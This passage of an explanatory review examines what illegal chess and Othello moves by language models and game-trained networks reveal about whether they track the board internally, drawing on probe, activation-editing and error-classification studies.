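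The choice of notation made a smaller difference. Each answer gave the move in both standard notation and coordinates. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 33.8% of moves overall were illegal in standard notation and about 29.7% in coordinates. For GPT-3.5, the rate was higher in coordinates, at 80.3% compared with 74.7%. Because each pair of moves came from the same answer about the same board, how accurately the model tracked the pieces can't explain these differences of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

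### Move quality and written reasoning

The study also measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, so the average loss reflects both illegal moves and weak legal ones. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 838 centipawns per move on random boards, 650 of them from the penalty for illegal moves.

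Counting only legal moves, the same model's average loss was 26 points in known openings, 292 in random openings and 537 on random boards. GPT-4o's figures were 36, 325 and 535. The newer model played legally a little more often on random boards, but its legal moves there were no better. On these boards, none of the GPT models with little or no reasoning did better than a player choosing legal moves at random. Strong moves may be harder to find there because the two sides are often badly mismatched and many pieces are open to capture.

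Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress between generations is slowing, especially on unfamiliar positions. Illegal answers fell by 44% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 18% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But the comparison covers only three models and runs GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 1,000 known and random openings, a much larger improvement than either change of generation produced.

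The 500 random openings matter most because none of those positions appears in the database. With no illegal moves in 500 attempts, the true illegal-move rate on such positions is very probably below 1%, which recall of known positions can't explain. On random boards, almost all the remaining errors occur when the model is in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the positions where it was in check, and the published ranges imply a rate of about 0.9% in the rest.

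The paper nevertheless interprets reasoning as mainly a way to exploit memorised knowledge, because reasoning reduced the average loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in known openings, 7.2% in random openings and 3.8% on random boards. These figures are the total reduction divided by the number of tokens used. The total reduction was larger in random openings (85%) than in known ones (77%), but the reduction per token was smaller because GPT-5 wrote about 11,800 tokens per move in random openings and 3,400 in known ones.

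### Where the board is

A general-purpose model can get the board position from the prompt, from text it has already written, or from information computed inside the network. Only the last is a board model in the sense used for Othello-GPT and the small chess networks. GPT-5's results with moderate reasoning show that a model can usually apply the rules to a board it has been given when it can reason before answering. They don't test whether it could have tracked the pieces through a transcript.

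ChessArena's Blindfold mode withholds the board, so the model has to reconstruct the position from the moves, which it receives as a conversation. In one of the tests, these conversations averaged 47 turns. Liu and colleagues report that o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still played competently. But the mode also asks for a thorough analysis before each move, so a model can write down where the pieces are and refer back to that text later. The system as a whole would still really be tracking the board, but part of the record would be in the text instead of the activations. In another mode, which required an immediate move, nearly all the models played badly even though they were given the position in FEN.

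Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, answering at once from a transcript, made an illegal move in only two of 73 complete games after random openings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was given the board as a FEN and got 21% of single moves wrong in similar positions, which is odd if supplying the board makes the task easier. One plausible reason is that language models are trained on far more chess in the form of move lists than FENs. The model also has to decode the FEN, and an unusual row of letters may be split into unfamiliar tokens. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other ways of presenting the board. An illegal move after a FEN may therefore come from misreading the board or from misapplying a rule.

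Acher's 0.026% is the most informative of these rates about whether a network tracks the board internally, because the model saw only moves, had no list of options, got one attempt and could not write out the position. It is also lower than the illegal-move rate of any chess-trained transcript model discussed earlier, although those rates come from different positions. The games averaged 50 moves and ran as long as 174, far beyond what a memorised opening could cover. Local rules of thumb could still explain the low rate, as they could for the smaller networks, and most of the games began from ordinary openings against an engine playing sensible chess.

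A model that rarely makes illegal moves in ordinary play can still be led into one. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher used a simple sequence of four moves to lead both versions of GPT-5 into an illegal move, as he had done with o3 and DeepSeek-R1. He acknowledges that this is one hand-picked example, so it gives no rate, but it shows that written reasoning doesn't guarantee legal play, even a few moves into a game.

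Outside researchers can study gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only through its outputs, because OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its training games. They cannot check how many of Acher's positions were in its training data, or decode a board from its activations when it makes an illegal move.

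## What illegal moves show about the board a model encodes

When a small game-trained network makes an illegal move, researchers can decode a board from its activations and check whether the move would be legal on that board. Even without decoding, some illegal moves suggest that the network encodes the board incorrectly, while others could just as well come from a rule it hasn't learned.

### Which errors point to a wrong board

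Balogh and Jelasity sort the failures of their chess models into seven types. The examples below use the game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 d7d6 e1g1, with Black to move.

| Type of failure | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from an empty square | d7d5 | Missed that the pawn left d7 |
| Moves an opponent's piece | f3e5 | Wrong piece on f3, or wrong player to move |
| Chooses a piece that can't legally move | c6d4 | Missed that the pawn left d7, or ignored the pin |
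| Moves a piece in a way it can't move | g8h7 | Wrong piece on g8, or wrong rule for knights |
| Makes another illegal move with a movable piece | h8h5 | Missed the pawn on h6, or ignored that rooks can't jump |
| Writes something that isn't a move | e8q | Failed to follow the notation |
| Predicts too early that the game is over | – | Wrong board, wrong rule, or an expected resignation |

Balogh and Jelasity regard only the first two types as clear signs that the encoded board is wrong. The move c6d4 shows why most of the others are ambiguous. A network might allow it because it still encodes Black's pawn on d7, where the pawn would shield the king from White's bishop, or because it encodes every piece correctly but hasn't learned about pins.

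Even a move from an empty square proves that the encoded board is wrong only if the network uses that board to choose its moves. A network that relied on rules of thumb might play d7d5 because it is a common reply to d2d4, even if its activations encoded that d7 was empty.

### How often each kind occurs

Balogh and Jelasity publish the frequencies only as charts. Their strongest opponent, the illegal move oracle, produced a larger share of the ambiguous errors in the third, fourth and fifth rows than the weaker opponents did. So the most effective attack is not especially good at revealing that a model encodes the wrong board. Balogh and Jelasity also warn that an error may be rare in their charts because another error was easier to provoke, not because the model avoids it.

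Toshniwal and colleagues give exact error counts, but their test supplies the starting square of a piece that can move, which rules out the two types of error that most clearly indicate a wrong board. They sort the remaining errors into four classes. The rarest is a destination that no piece could reach from that square, and every model made fewer than five such errors per 1,000 prompts. The table shows the other three classes for prompts with a randomly chosen piece, the harder version of the test.

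| Training games | Piece can't move that way | Another piece is in the way | Own king left open to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 173 | 90 | 80 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 54 | 72 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 26 | 49 |

Toshniwal and colleagues interpret the errors in the first column as failures to track which piece is on the starting square. A move along a blocked path could mean that the model has lost track of another piece or hasn't learned that the path must be clear. As in the easier version of the test, the errors that imply a wrong board nearly disappear with more training games, while the ambiguous ones decline slowly.

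In one variant of the experiment, the researchers added a letter for the type of piece to every move, in both training and testing, to see whether knowing the moving piece helps with the other errors. When the model was trained on 15,000 games and given the piece that the player actually moved, errors about how the piece moves fell from 168 to 1, but blocked moves rose from 48 to 99. Part of this rise comes from how the errors are sorted, because a move counts as blocked only if the piece could otherwise have made it. But with 200,000 games, the model still made 13 blocked moves with the letters and 10 without, so naming the piece didn't help it avoid blocked moves.

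In another variant, with letters on only 15% of the training moves, the model could locate the player's movable pieces almost perfectly. It still chose an illegal destination for the piece the player moved in 30 of 1,000 prompts. None of the 30 errors involved a piece moving like the wrong type. In 19 cases another piece was in the way, and in the other 11 the move left the king open to capture. The model had probably not lost track of the piece it was moving, but it may have misplaced a blocking or attacking piece, since the location test didn't cover the opponent's pieces.

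### Whether mistakes fit one wrong board

Several mistakes in the same position can be more informative than one. If a network failed to register the move d7d6 in the example, it should allow both c6d4 and d7d5, and it should reject the legal bishop move c8d7 because it still represents a pawn on d7. A network that only ignored pins would allow c6d4 but get the other two right. Mistakes that all fit the same wrong board are evidence that the network encodes a board and uses it.

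Wolfram and Schein used similar reasoning in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), testing whether GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they changed the prompt. The mistakes were consistent across wordings and languages, but results were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

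Consistency across wordings is weak evidence of a world model, because a model using a fixed rule of thumb would also give the same wrong answer every time. Inconsistent answers to different questions are stronger evidence against a world model, but a model could have a coherent one and use it unreliably. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about whether a game-trained network's illegal moves would all be legal on a single incorrect board.

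The closest result for a game-trained network comes from Vafa and colleagues' Mamba network, whose reconstructed Othello boards were often wrong but frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. Such mistakes wouldn't lead to an illegal next move, so a researcher who looked only at illegal moves would miss them.

### Reading and editing the board in Othello

The strongest support for inferring a board model from legal moves comes from the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games. Their best probe of that network misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, at layer 7 of 8. For the network trained on championship games, the best probe misclassified 9.4%, or about six per board, and the network made far more illegal predictions. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if legal predictions depended on the encoded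 board.

The random-game network's top prediction is illegal only once in 10,000 positions, although the board that the probe decodes has about one wrong square on average. Either the probe wrongly decodes squares that the network encodes correctly, or most wrong squares don't affect whether the top-ranked move is legal.

Li and colleagues' edits to the activations are evidence that the network uses this information. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information and can restore the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

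After these edits, the network averaged only 0.12 errors per position across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it left out. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This second result is especially strong evidence because no training game contained those boards, so the network can't have memorised them and must have computed the legal moves from the edited information.

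Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the network's top prediction. In the random-game network, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because a good move depends on more of the board than a legal one.

### Correct boards and illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity found much less connection between the decoded board and the chosen move in their chess models. Their linear probe scores each possible content of a square (one of twelve pieces, or nothing) by a weighted sum of activations from the last of the network's 12 layers. For half of the models, they trained the probe together with the network, so the network also learned to make the board readable. For the other half, they added the probe after training.

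Jointly trained probes were nearly perfect for the models trained on the largest datasets. With next-token training on 10 million random games, the probe read 100.00% of squares correctly, to two decimal places, but 0.15% of the model's moves on unseen games were illegal. These figures don't show that the model encoded the right board when it made those moves. An error rate of 0.005% per square would round to zero but could put a wrong square on about 0.3% of boards, enough to account for every illegal move. Researchers have to check the illegal moves themselves to rule out board errors as the cause.

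Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a model uses the board that a probe decodes from it. In their games, the opponent always played the legal move that made the probe's decoding least accurate. If the model chose its moves using the decoded board, these errors should often lead to illegal moves. The attack did make the probes less accurate, but it provoked an illegal move in only 13.4% of games against the ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games. Another opponent, the illegal move oracle, did so in 44.5%. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the causal link between the decoded board and the model's moves is weak.

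Games against the probe attack averaged 44 moves after the opening, compared with 107 against random play, so the attack looks more effective when illegal moves are counted per turn. The model made an illegal move on about 0.6% of its turns against the attack and 0.17% against random play. It therefore tends to make more illegal moves in positions where the probe makes errors. This doesn't show that errors in the encoded board caused the illegal moves, since probe errors and illegal moves may both be more common in difficult positions.

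The researchers' next comparison addresses this directly, but their paper describes it in two incompatible ways. A table's caption defines the reported figures as the share of the illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, while the main text defines them as the share that are also illegal there. Only the caption can be right, because the shares are lowest for nearly perfect probes, and a move that is illegal on the true board is also illegal on a correctly decoded one. The caption also fits the researchers' conclusion that the attack doesn't succeed by misleading the probe.

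| Training games (next-token models) | Squares read correctly, probe added later | Squares read correctly, joint training | Illegal moves legal on decoded board, probe added later | Illegal moves legal on decoded board, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.16% | 98.31% | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| 2 million random | 91.78% | 99.96% | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| 10 million random | 95.54% | 100.00% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
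| 500,000 Millionbase | 90.14% | 98.79% | 30.5% | 25.8% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96.40% | 99.99% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 96.98% | 100.00% | 19.3% | 2.3% |

(The accuracies are for ordinary unseen games. The shares of illegal moves are for games against the probe attack.)

If a model applied the correct rules to the decoded board, all of its illegal moves would be legal on that board. For the Lichess model without joint training, only 19.3% of illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, so errors in that board can't explain the rest. Such errors may explain more of the illegal moves in weaker models. With all-moves training on the Millionbase games, more than half were legal on the decoded board.

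But 19.3% could still be far more than chance. A decoded board with a few wrong squares makes only some illegal moves legal, so a model that didn't use this board might play such moves much less often. Balogh and Jelasity don't report this baseline rate, so a sizeable minority of the illegal moves may have come from the model losing track of a piece.

The accuracy figures also overstate how well the probes that the researchers added later decode the board, because many chess squares are empty and easy to get right. On squares that contained a piece, or where the probe wrongly predicted one, accuracy was 91.8% for the Lichess model and 88.1% for the model trained on 10 million random games. Some of the disagreement between the decoded board and the chosen move could therefore come from probe errors. This is a much smaller problem for the jointly trained probes, whose accuracy on those squares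 was close to 100% for the same datasets.

### Whether the last layer is the right place to look

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of their models. But they decode the board only from the last layer, and the network may have finished using it by then.

Othello networks seem to work this way. In Li and colleagues' random-game network, the probe's error rate rises from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8, perhaps because the network no longer needs all the details. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* similarly describes the first five layers as building up the board and the next two as working out the legal moves. If the chess networks do the same, the board in their last layer may be an unused copy left over from earlier layers. Joint training could even create an unused copy, because it rewards the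 network for making the board readable in the last layer whether or not the network uses it there.

Another of Balogh and Jelasity's tests has the same weakness. For each position, they calculated which change to the last layer's activations would improve the move prediction and which would improve the decoded board. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model, with a cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. One would expect this if the moves didn't depend on the board, but it could also happen if the network had used the board several layers earlier.

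The probe also reads the board only from the activations at the end of the previous move, when the network is about to predict a starting square. The network predicts the destination one token later, from activations the probe doesn't examine. Errors such as g8h7 and h8h5 arise at this later step, so the network could have represented the board correctly when it predicted the starting square, then lost part of that representation or used it badly when it predicted the destination.

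Editing a network's activations is a more direct test of whether it uses the board it encodes. Balogh and Jelasity didn't do this, but Karvonen did, with chess networks trained on the same collection of Lichess games. Erasing a piece from the larger network's activations changed which moves it chose, so at least one chess network of this general kind uses board information to choose its moves. The probe tests don't contradict this, and they are too indirect to show that other networks don't use board information.

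But the objection doesn't explain the illegal moves of the jointly trained models. A single layer is unlikely to reconstruct a whole board from the moves, so the earlier layers probably contained most of the board too. For the three largest datasets, at least 94% of the illegal moves that the probe attack provoked from the jointly trained next-token models were illegal on the decoded board. These models had apparently tracked the pieces well enough to rule out the moves they played. Either they misapplied a rule, or the relevant part of the board became available too late in the computation to affect the choice.

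An illegal move is therefore poor evidence that a network encodes a piece on the wrong square. This is less clear for networks without joint training, because their probes get about two or three squares per board wrong even with the largest datasets.

### Rules that each cover part of the board

A network can have a useful model of the board and still make illegal moves if it relies on many rules that each work in most cases. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by the LessWrong user jylin04 and three co-authors, suggests that the Othello network trained on random games computes the board in this way, using many independent rules, each covering a small area. The researchers don't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact procedure.

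One of the rules they found applies when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This is often right, because the disc on A4 may have captured along that row. It is wrong if the move captured only in another direction and the disc on B4 or C4 still belongs to the player to move. In such cases, the network doesn't get the colours right until other rules correct the mistake in later layers.

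The network seems to work out legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons, the network's basic computing units, that each detect one or more patterns for a particular square almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. They may help because corner squares are rarely legal early in a random game, but they could cause errors if a corner became legal unusually early.

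*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this account more systematically. For each neuron, the researchers trained a small decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron will respond, using up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They worked about as well when the researchers replaced the true board with one decoded from the network, as expected if these neurons respond to the board the network encodes.

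Legal-move accuracy stayed high when the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons with the trees' predictions, but dropped sharply when they removed those neurons. They also removed only the neurons associated with one pattern for one square, such as a diagonal capture that made H3 legal. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did.

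Removing those neurons therefore left a gap in one part of what the network had learned, while the rest still worked. The gap hardly affected accuracy. Even in positions where the missing pattern mattered, the top predictions were all legal 99.8% of the time, partly because a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. A network with many small gaps could likewise score almost perfectly on typical games and fail against an opponent who looks for them.

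This is a good explanation of why accuracy fails in some groups of positions, but it still involves a board model, because the local rules in the earlier layers compute a board that the pattern neurons use. The rules would be an unreliable board model if they missed some positions, and an exact one if together they covered every case.

In the discussion below the LessWrong report, several commenters questioned whether "heuristics" is the right word. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board from one move into its calculation for the next. One commenter noted that an exact program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel. Finding many local rules inside a network therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks a general procedure.

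The network's errors could show whether the rules leave gaps. The LessWrong researchers suggest that the 0.01% of illegal predictions may come from rare cases that the rules handle badly, and they propose studying them next. If they are right, the illegal moves should cluster around particular combinations of discs and be traceable to a rule that misfired. The rules found so far wouldn't be enough for a complete analysis. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a simple tree, and the 2025 study cites other work that found circuits that pass disc ownership from one move to the next without such rules.
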